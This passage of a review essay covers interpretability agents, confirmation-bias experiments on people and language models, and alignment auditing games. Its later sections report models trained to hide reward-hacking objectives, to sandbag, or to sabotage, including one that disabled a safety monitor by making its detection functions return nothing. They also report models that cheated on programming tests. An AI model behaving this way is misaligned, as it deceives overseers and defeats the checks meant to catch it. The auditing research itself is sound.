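Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines which words it reads from and another that determines what it passes on. The measure has three steps:

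1. Swap the first set of weights between two heads and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change. Do the same separately for the second set, and average the two changes. This is the distance between the heads.
2. For each head, find its average distance *a* from the other heads in its group and its average distance *b* from the heads in the nearest other group.
3. Compute (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*) and average the result over all heads.

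A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.6. A negative score means that the head is more like those in another group. The team computed the scores for five of the circuits, using 40 examples for each:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
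| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were much better than random ones but, on average, worse than the published ones. Its best attempt sometimes scored higher than the published grouping. For acronyms, it scored 0.30 against 0.16, but the one-shot baseline's best attempt also scored 0.30. These are the highest scores from repeated attempts, so they partly reflect luck.

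An agent can score well on this measure with a grouping that nobody has published. But the measure doesn't test whether the agent's description of a group is right, because heads that do the same job will be close together whatever the agent writes about them. Two heads that hardly matter to the task may also seem similar, since swapping them changes little.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided doubtful answer keys by using 84 small networks compiled from known programs. Further training made the weights look more natural while keeping the same circuit. Together, the networks have 163 parts to explain. One network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so it turns "c, x, a" into 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its first part marks each "x", and its second part averages the marks.

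Their agent observes each part and then validates one hypothesis at a time, in the loop described earlier. The team tried four language models:

| Model | Correct type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
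| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. There are only five types of role, and one accounts for 72 of the 163 parts, so always choosing it would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

Khan and colleagues also rated some of the agent's work by hand, covering 17 parts. For the three stronger models, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. Their plans for testing the hypotheses scored lower, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Khan and colleagues conclude that the agent fails more often at validating hypotheses than at proposing them.

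This finding doesn't show that the agents consider enough possibilities. The rating measured whether a hypothesis fitted the agent's own observations, and several incompatible hypotheses can fit the same observations. Validation also had only a modest effect on the final answers: without it, correct accounts of the whole task fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini, from 75% to 65% for Claude and from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4. The agents could therefore reach most of their correct answers from the first hypothesis.

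Claude did equally well on the whole-task measure when it worked in Claude Code, a general coding tool, without the prescribed steps. It intervened in only 15 of the 31 networks, relied on observation in 12, and in the other four worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. An agent can therefore succeed by guessing here too, even though it has no published explanation to remember.

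It can succeed because the programs consist of steps that people would choose, such as counting, sorting and matching. The benchmark cannot show whether an agent would recognise a mechanism that no person would write. For example, someone asked to program addition modulo 113 would add the numbers and take the remainder, and would be unlikely to use rotations around five circles and add up the cosines. An agent could get a perfect score on all 84 networks and still look for a remainder step in a network that adds by rotation.

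Performance on these networks didn't reliably predict performance on a naturally trained one either. Khan and colleagues tested three of the models on ten parts of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had linked to adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and two partly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had given the best accounts of the artificial networks, described one correctly and seven incorrectly. It often described a part as causing the answer because the part's output was correlated with the answer.

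### Several hypotheses at once

An agent that tests one hypothesis at a time may stop at the first one that passes. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, which found the feature for informal French, keeps several hypotheses and compares them. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. The hypotheses are then ranked on seven measures, and the agent uses the weakest results to propose revisions.

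The team compared a one-shot label with up to four revisions. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If a label and four independent revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. If the revisions were nearly identical, that figure would be closer to 50%. The results for Gemini and Claude may therefore reflect a real improvement, but the win rates alone don't establish it.

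In the French example, all four revisions mention informal or colloquial French and troubleshooting, and they differ mainly in wording. They improve on the original label, but together they add only one new idea.

For another feature, the label "coding snippets and equations" ranked only slightly above "terms related to medical research and methodologies", and the agent reported that the feature had several meanings. Reporting both is more honest than choosing one, but two mediocre labels might also score about equally because the feature has a single meaning that neither describes.

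### Newer models

Agents have improved since these experiments, and Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten of them, including several based on models from the second half of 2026. Each agent received a concept, such as the Portuguese language or a clinical symptom, and had to find the best match among 131,072 entries in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. It could write texts and see which entries they activated. The researchers then checked how well the chosen entry separated the concept from similar texts, and whether strengthening it steered the model towards the concept. They compared the results with reference entries that experts had selected:

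| Agent | Separation (0 to 100) | Steering (0 to 100) | Entries tested | Went back for more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 32 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 80 | 62% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 52 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0 | 30.2 | 20 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 22.4 | 67 | 88% |
| Reference entries | 98.9 | 57.8 | | |

The last column is the share of investigations in which the agent searched for new candidates after testing its first ones. Searching again was not enough to find a better candidate. Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly always did so but ranked sixth in overall score, while Kimi K3 rarely did so and ranked first.

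Misreading the evidence was a more obvious problem. Opus 5 ran a good test, comparing the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then chose an entry with a higher activation on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for clinical symptoms and chose an entry with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that contained none. It dismissed this activation as negligible in its report.

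Agents also rejected promising candidates that failed a test. While looking for the concept of a cat, Opus 5 found an entry that was strongly active on sentences about cats. It then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", which also activated the entry, and concluded that the entry detected the letters "cat".

The large gap in steering that Tan and colleagues emphasise partly reflects the tools the agents had. While searching, the agents could see only activations and could not try steering with an entry before choosing it, whereas at least some of the reference entries came from a public collection of entries already known to work for steering. The agents also received the concept in advance, so the benchmark tests how well they find an entry for a known concept, not whether they would think of an unfamiliar concept.

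### An agent that learns from its successes

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the agent's task to writing three hypotheses about a dictionary entry: what activates it, which words it promotes, and how the two are related. For example, an entry might be active on "cat" and "kitten" and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely", so an explanation that mentioned only cats or only cuteness would be incomplete.

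The two meanings were not equivalent in 70.7% of the entries for which the agent had reliable accounts of both ends. A system that allows only one label per entry would miss this difference, however many labels it tried. People improved the hypothesis space in this way by redesigning the task.

One of the agent's tools also deals with the problem that FIND exposed, by inserting every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and recording which ones activate the entry. The agent therefore no longer has to come up with "arachnid" itself. Its descriptions of what activates an entry eventually scored 88.5%, compared with 91.4% when it started from examples in a large collection of text. Searching single words will still miss entries that respond only to longer patterns, unless the agent comes up with a suitable context.

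After a successful revision, the agent saves a note about what worked, and it turns recurring lessons into general advice for later entries. On entries the agent had not seen, these notes raised the share of explanations that passed all three tests from 58% to 92%. They also helped with a different model and dictionary.

This is a large improvement, but it could make the agent's hypotheses more alike. The notes record ways of passing these particular tests, and one test requires a clear relationship in meaning between an entry's inputs and its effects, so an entry cannot pass if neither people nor language models recognise such a relationship. Liu and colleagues found that two researchers mostly agreed with the automated scores for these relationships, which suggests that the agent doesn't usually invent them but doesn't show that it would notice an unfamiliar one.

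### Where agents get their hypotheses

Head 9.9 in the indirect object circuit provides the clearest sign that an agent's workflow limits the hypotheses it proposes. In the published explanation, earlier heads identify the repeated name and steer head 9.9 away from it, so head 9.9 copies the remaining name. In the example printed by Haklay and colleagues, all five of the agent's hypotheses describe something head 9.9 might do by itself, such as finding the person who isn't acting or reading from a certain position. The agent concludes that the head applies a rule for identifying who receives something.

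The agent studied each head separately, so it had little chance to consider that other heads had done part of the work. Asking for five hypotheses did not help, because none of them questioned the procedure's assumption that each head could be explained separately. Claude could recite the published explanation when asked, but in this run it gave a different and probably worse one. In this case, the way people had divided up the task constrained the agent more than the literature in its training data did.

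Instructions can also narrow the search. Haklay and colleagues repeatedly told their agent to test whether a head carries information about meaning or position, the two options human researchers usually consider. The instructions in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) list categories of bias for the agent to consider and give an example of a classifier that prefers white dogs. MAIA is instructed to propose several hypotheses but to update them only when new images activate the neuron more strongly than before. This rule discourages the agent from revising a hypothesis after an unexpectedly weak activation, which is often the best evidence against the hypothesis.

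Screening after the search can also remove ideas. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system first uses statistics to find features that distinguish groups of texts, which could reveal something unexpected. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps only 0.2% to 4%. Most of the rest may well be noise, but this step is also likely to discard features that the language model can't interpret.

Barez and colleagues report that agents gained no clear advantage from a more powerful tool, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also point out that an agent can usefully explain a model's behaviour without examining the model's internals, though such an explanation need not describe the mechanism.

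Agents widened the search in some respects, since they found exceptions to published labels, tried sentences that the original researchers had not reported, and could check every word in a vocabulary. But these were mostly new tests and refinements of familiar kinds of explanation. None of the experiments gave an agent a network with a known mechanism that people would not have thought of, so we can't tell from them how often an agent would propose such a mechanism. Khan and colleagues came closest to ruling out that agents were recalling published answers, because they chose a Llama circuit published after the models' reported training cutoffs, but people had already found that mechanism.

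## Experiments on confirmation bias in people and in language models

Agents that explain circuits tend to be weaker at checking hypotheses than at proposing them, and MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first idea. Psychologists have studied the same weakness in people since 1960, mostly with a guessing game about numbers. Researchers now test language models with versions of that game.

### The 2-4-6 task

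Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. If they were wrong, they could keep trying, up to a total of 45 minutes.

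The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Suppose a student guesses that the numbers go up by two and tries 6, 8, 10, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. The answer will always be "yes", because any numbers that go up by two are also increasing. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help either, because the answer is "no", as the student expects. The student can discover the mistake only by trying numbers that don't go up by two but still get a "yes", such as 2, 4, 7.

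Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no conflicting sets. The 22 also made their first announcement sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8 for the six.

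Students tended to keep their first ideas. The reason that 18 of the 22 gave for their first set became at least part of the rule they announced. More than half the time, students who were told that their rule was wrong next proposed another set that fitted it. Three students repeatedly announced the same rule in different words. One of them said that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, then that the same number was added each time.

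### When looking for a "yes" is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to calling this behaviour a bias. The students were using a positive test strategy, and whether it fails depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose the guess is still "goes up by two", but the true rule varies:

| True rule | Positive test that exposes the error | Negative test that exposes the error |
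|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | None | 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | None |

Wason deliberately chose a rule broader than the obvious guesses, so positive tests, which try examples that fit the guess, could never reveal the error. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, only positive tests can reveal the error, and a student who kept trying examples that don't fit the guess would be misled.

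Positive tests are also often efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictionary entry is active on 1% of texts and a researcher's label also describes 1% of texts, but only half of the texts that fit the label activate the entry. Testing a text that fits the label then has a 50% chance of exposing the error. Texts that activate the entry but don't fit the label make up 0.5% of all texts, so testing a random text from the 99% that don't fit has only about a 0.5% chance (0.5 / 99) of exposing the error, roughly a hundredth of the chance with a positive test.

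Positive tests, which try inputs that fit the label, work well when the label is too broad. If an entry labelled "years" responds only to years ending in 7, trying 1950 reveals the problem. These tests fail when the label is too narrow, such as "sums ending in 5" for a unit that responds to every multiple of 5. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Wason's students because they can also collect inputs that activate the unit and read them. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too. It can expose a narrow label if the collection is varied enough, since the inputs here would include sums ending in 0. With sentences from only one website, a BERT neuron's top examples were all about the meaning of songs, so a label saying that would have passed the test.

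Students also did much better when the experimenter gave them a second rule to find. Klayman and Ha describe a version in which Tweney and colleagues called increasing sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of answering "yes" and "no". Students used even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated MED as a separate hypothesis and tried sets they expected to be MED. A sceptic would have used the same sets to test a guess about DAX, so looking for a second rule helped the students succeed without making them more sceptical.

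People may also test a hypothesis differently when they came up with it themselves. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a set of experiments from 1989, found that undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to generate them. This is a reason to have one person propose a label for a feature and another choose the test cases.

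### Language models play the same game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a harder version. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 79, 43, 31 are all prime, are all positive, never increase and include at least one prime. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, tests a new set of numbers and is told whether the set fits the hidden rule.

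The researchers tested eleven set-ups, five in which a model answered directly and six in which it first wrote out its reasoning. Three Qwen3 models were tested both ways. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model, answering directly, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model mostly tested sets that fitted its current guess, with ratios of disconfirming to confirming tests from 0.14 to 0.72. These ratios pool all of a model's games, so they are only roughly comparable with Wason's. Set-ups with a higher ratio tended to succeed more often.

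One might expect longer reasoning to make a model more sceptical of its guesses. In the three models that the team tested both ways, the ratio fell:

| Model | Success, answering directly | Success, with reasoning | Ratio, answering directly | Ratio, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

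Reasoning therefore helped in some other way, perhaps by leading the models to better guesses. The ratio is also a harsh measure here because, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, their hidden rules were generally broad, like Wason's, so positive tests were less useful than in many other problems.

The team then tried two remedies from research on people. The first prompt told the model to pick a property of its last set and construct a set with the opposite property. The second used the DAX and MED rules. Across the six set-ups with reasoning, the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Across the five without reasoning, the first prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. The second prompt, which gives people a second hypothesis, therefore seems to need a model that can keep track of both. The researchers also trained models to behave this way without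 the prompt, and the training carried over to another rule-discovery task and to correcting mistakes in mathematics.

A model can also go wrong earlier, by forming a hypothesis when there is nothing to explain. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with about 100 people per task. In one task, participants read 26 statements about members of one community and 13 about members of another. About 69% of the statements about each community were favourable, so they gave no reason to prefer either. People chose a teammate from the less-described community more than 40% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. Most models did so significantly less often.

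Mai and colleagues conclude that models link the larger group with good behaviour. But someone who dislikes uncertainty might reasonably choose the group they know more about, so a model's choice of the larger group doesn't alone prove that it inferred a false pattern. Interpretability research offers more direct evidence. The people who judged sentences for BERT neurons seldom saw a pattern in random sets, while the language model that labelled the "Stark" entry in a random network proposed authority as its theme.

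### Agents that ignore their own results

Research agents have to decide what to test, run the test and interpret the result, without anyone telling them "yes" or "no". *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution or how an electrical circuit was wired.

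A language model labelled each step of an agent's record as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or an update, and marked which steps depended on which. The researchers then searched the records for patterns:

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief because a result refuted it | 26% |
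| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

Agents ignored evidence in 82% of the procedural tasks and 60% of the tasks that required hypotheses. The 60% figure is more relevant to interpretability, where following a procedure is rarely enough.

One reason for caution about these numbers is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models tested. The 26% is a share of all records, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so it does not mean that agents resisted three out of four refutations.

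Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better software around the model can't fix the problem. In their statistical analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice between two agent designs accounted for 1.5%. On the harder tasks, giving an agent the opening steps of an earlier successful run didn't help unless they supplied nearly the whole run. However, both agent designs were general-purpose and not built to counter confirmation bias. Simple prompts helped models find number rules, so more targeted changes seem worth trying.

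Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked closely at a smaller number of runs. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a simulated particle detector to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. One good method is to measure how much of the light arrives within about a nanosecond of the first flash, because muons produce a sharp early burst.

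Eulig told five agents, falsely, that electrons would have the larger early share. All five checked this claim and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and defended it with claims that its own results contradicted. For example, its explanation relied on a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its table showed 6.73. In this one case, the agent scrutinized the hypothesis it was given more closely than its own.

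Five other agents received no hints, and none found a timing measure that worked at every distance. Three of them made the mistake of measuring early light relative to the length of each event instead of in nanoseconds. This relative measure separated the particles well at 10 metres but not at all at 25, and all three agents gave a false explanation of why it worked.

Five more agents had to follow a checklist that included asking what could be wrong with their conclusions. This self-criticism made their claims safer, in that none defended a false mechanism, but it did not lead any of them to a measure that worked throughout. Four tried only time windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which were too wide to show the burst. When Eulig supplied the right measure, five out of five agents reproduced it.

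If researchers asked a different model for that idea, it might suggest much the same things. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two areas of natural science. They suspect this is partly because training on human preferences rewards answers that annotators find familiar.

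### Evidence against a familiar answer

Holding on to a familiar idea despite contrary evidence can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one hypothesis against another after an experiment are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the result is under the first than under the second. If somebody starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a textbook law, and a result is 20 times more likely under a rival, the law is still favoured by 99 / 20, or about 5 to 1. Calling this bias requires showing that the starting odds were unreasonable or that the person misjudged the evidence.

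Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, tested agents on simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics. In one, gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. The agent, built on Claude Code, saw a table of measurements with neutral variable names and had to state the law. A program then checked whether the stated law predicted new data and, separately, whether it had the right form:

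| Altered law | Predicted new data | Recovered the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Air resistance | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All altered laws | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The gravity results are encouraging, since agents usually abandoned the familiar exponent of 2. One agent noticed that the orbit slowly rotated, which doesn't happen with an exponent of 2, and arrived at 2.30. The agents' predictions probably failed because small errors in the other constants built up over many orbits.

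In one of the runs on air resistance, the true exponent was 1.6 and the agent's own fit gave about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar linear law, with an exponent of 1, because it was simpler. The linear law passed both tests on new data, with errors of about 2% and 8% against a limit of 10%. A similar choice in interpretability would be hard to catch, because the wrong explanation could also make good predictions on held-out inputs.

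When Chauhan published the study, the program had graded 22 of 60 planned trials, and only two of those used unaltered laws. Two trials are too few to tell how many of the failures happened because the true law was unfamiliar and how many because the problem was hard, and Chauhan makes no claim about the cause.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) prepared three versions of the data files for 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, with the evidence for the correct answer intact, missing or reversed. Agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. Accuracy was 41% when a correct answer counted only if the agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was missing, and switched to the answer that the reversed evidence supported.

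In one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, then asked the agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, as the only option left. The answer was correct, and the benchmark gave it full marks.

An expert might do the same, since a biologist whose file contradicted a well-established fact about a gene would have good reason to suspect the file. Zhang and Li therefore hid the names of the genes, and the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence on ten questions rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could read the data well enough, but recognising the genes had kept them from relying on it.

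The same experiment would suit interpretability agents. Corrupting the data did not settle how much Claude relied on memory when it explained the indirect object circuit. Researchers could renumber the heads, or edit the network so that two heads swap roles, and check whether the agent's explanation changes to match.

### Choosing better experiments than experts

The newest result is much more favourable to agents. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research, using eight new tasks such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed an experiment in words, a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) carried it out, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor.

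The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent but chose experiments and interpreted results without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and models were compared with the best attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 over seven tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. It refused one other task. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

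An agent that routinely ignored its results would probably not do this well. Ríos-García and colleagues tested three models, all from 2025 or earlier, so their 68% figure may no longer describe the best agents.

But Jaffe and Sherburn scored how good the final result was, not whether the model understood why. They also chose tasks with quick feedback, which they say may overstate progress. Each experiment returns a score that soon reveals a bad idea. If a model finds a mix of training data that works, it can keep the improvement even if its explanation is wrong, as the agents with the particle detector did at 10 metres. In interpretability, the explanation is the result, and no score measures whether it is true. The usual substitute, the naming score, is often as high for random networks as for trained ones.

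### People who interpret networks

None of these experiments studied professional interpretability researchers. Their work resembles Wason's task, since they guess what a component does, choose inputs and see how it responds. But they have months instead of 45 minutes, and colleagues who can propose rival hypotheses. Klayman and Ha cite evidence that people test more widely when they have enough opportunities and are not rushed. The experiments with students therefore show which kind of error to look for, which is proposing a label or mechanism that is too narrow but passes every positive test. They don't show how often researchers make this error.

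The history of research on networks that multiply permutations fits both views, because individual teams kept explanations that were partly wrong and other teams corrected them. Audits of published work cover more cases, but they examine what researchers wrote and ran, not how they chose their tests.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether ten well-known papers stated what must be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, if switching off a set of attention heads ruins the model's answers, this shows that those heads are the whole mechanism only if no other part contributes. None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions or a test that could have shown one to be false, though three partly checked how sensitive their results were. Five treated a good score on a validation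 measure as enough to support a causal claim.

These omissions are consistent with confirmation bias, but they have other possible explanations. Authors may have thought an assumption too obvious to mention, or run a check without reporting it. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. When two people coded 30 papers from their titles and abstracts, they agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

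In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs a research project's code and checks whether the project's claims match its evidence, its results can be reproduced and its findings hold in new settings. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence.

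These percentages overstate the problem, because a project counted as failing if it missed a single item on a list in any of three runs, and many failures were missing packages or mismatched array sizes. The average failure rate for individual consistency checks was 27%. Some of the failures look like selective use of evidence. One AI agent evaluated its circuit on only a subset of the examples, but the full replication gave a correlation of 0.72, higher than the reported 0.66, so the selection had not made the agent's result look better.

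The checking agent agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it could not see or run the code. This is a problem for a remedy in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written account of a circuit contains the required kinds of evidence. Such a tool can detect that a paper never mentions a control, but not that the researchers ran one and left it out.

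To detect that, an auditor needs to know what the researchers intended to do. Bai and colleagues compared the AI agents' written plans with the code the agents ran, partly to catch agents that had quietly replaced their planned method with one that gave better results. The human projects often had no separate plan, so Bai and colleagues reconstructed their goals and methods from the finished papers, which were written after the results were in and so would usually describe the hypothesis that survived.

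Preregistration would supply the missing record, because researchers would publish their hypotheses and tests before seeing the results. Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry for hypotheses generated by AI. An entry for a circuit could include at least one rival explanation and an intervention for which it and the main hypothesis predict different results. The researchers would then have a second hypothesis to look for, as participants did in the later version of Wason's task that used DAX and MED rules.

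## People, dictionaries and agents compared on the same task

A rival hypothesis can also come from a different source, which helps if the sources miss different things. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare several sources on the same task. A few studies have done this, either by hiding a behaviour in a language model for investigators to find or by searching for patterns in a large collection of text.

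### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a problem, and investigators who don't know what the problem is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game with human teams in 2025, using a model trained to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores from a grading system without doing what its designers wanted) and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It also cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

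Anthropic later gave the Marks game to a language-model agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

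Pooling runs can help even if every agent sticks with its first idea, because different agents may start with different ideas. If each run has an independent 13% chance of winning, four runs have a 43% chance (1 − 0.87⁴) of including at least one win.

The human success rate was higher, at 75%, but only four teams were tested and three succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 19% to 99%, which excludes the single agent's rate but includes the pooled one. Anthropic also developed its agent on the same game it used for the test, which may have raised the agent's score.

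Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. In one published example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed.

People and agents can also share the work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two benign versions. An agent called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly. The agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

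The agent had nevertheless nearly always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it was hard to pick out in the overall reports among many other signs of bad behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. In one, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor rewrote the monitor's detection functions so that they returned nothing.

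The person's contribution was to select the right evidence. The hypothesis of sabotage came from the rules of the game, so this exercise doesn't compare how well people and agents come up with hypotheses. It also involved one researcher and saboteurs not trained to hide their behaviour. The benign models misbehaved unusually often, and Treutlein and colleagues say the agent alone would have succeeded if they had compared the saboteurs with Anthropic's released model.

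### Which tools give an agent the right idea

AuditBench lets researchers repeat an auditing game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained four copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show each one. Two copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The two copies in each pair received different training against confessing.

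The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
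| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote up to 100 different prompts at once. Without this helper, the agent never tried the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The tools therefore helped only when something other than the agent supplied a wide range of inputs.

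Sparse dictionaries gave little benefit on average, but they helped with one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI. In one of the four versions of the model with this bias, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a dictionary. Active dictionary entries about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. The agent did better still with other tools, succeeding 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two of the tools with a helper.

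For another behaviour, the agent failed to use a good clue from the dictionary. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The agent saw a dictionary entry about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, while generating the right hypothesis from a large space is hard. Khan and colleagues instead found that agents fail more often at validating hypotheses than at proposing them, but the networks they tested ran short programs with familiar steps, so there were fewer plausible answers to choose from.

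A tool can also change which hypotheses an agent tests. In half of the runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it went on to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. With the summaries, it found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 when it had only chat.

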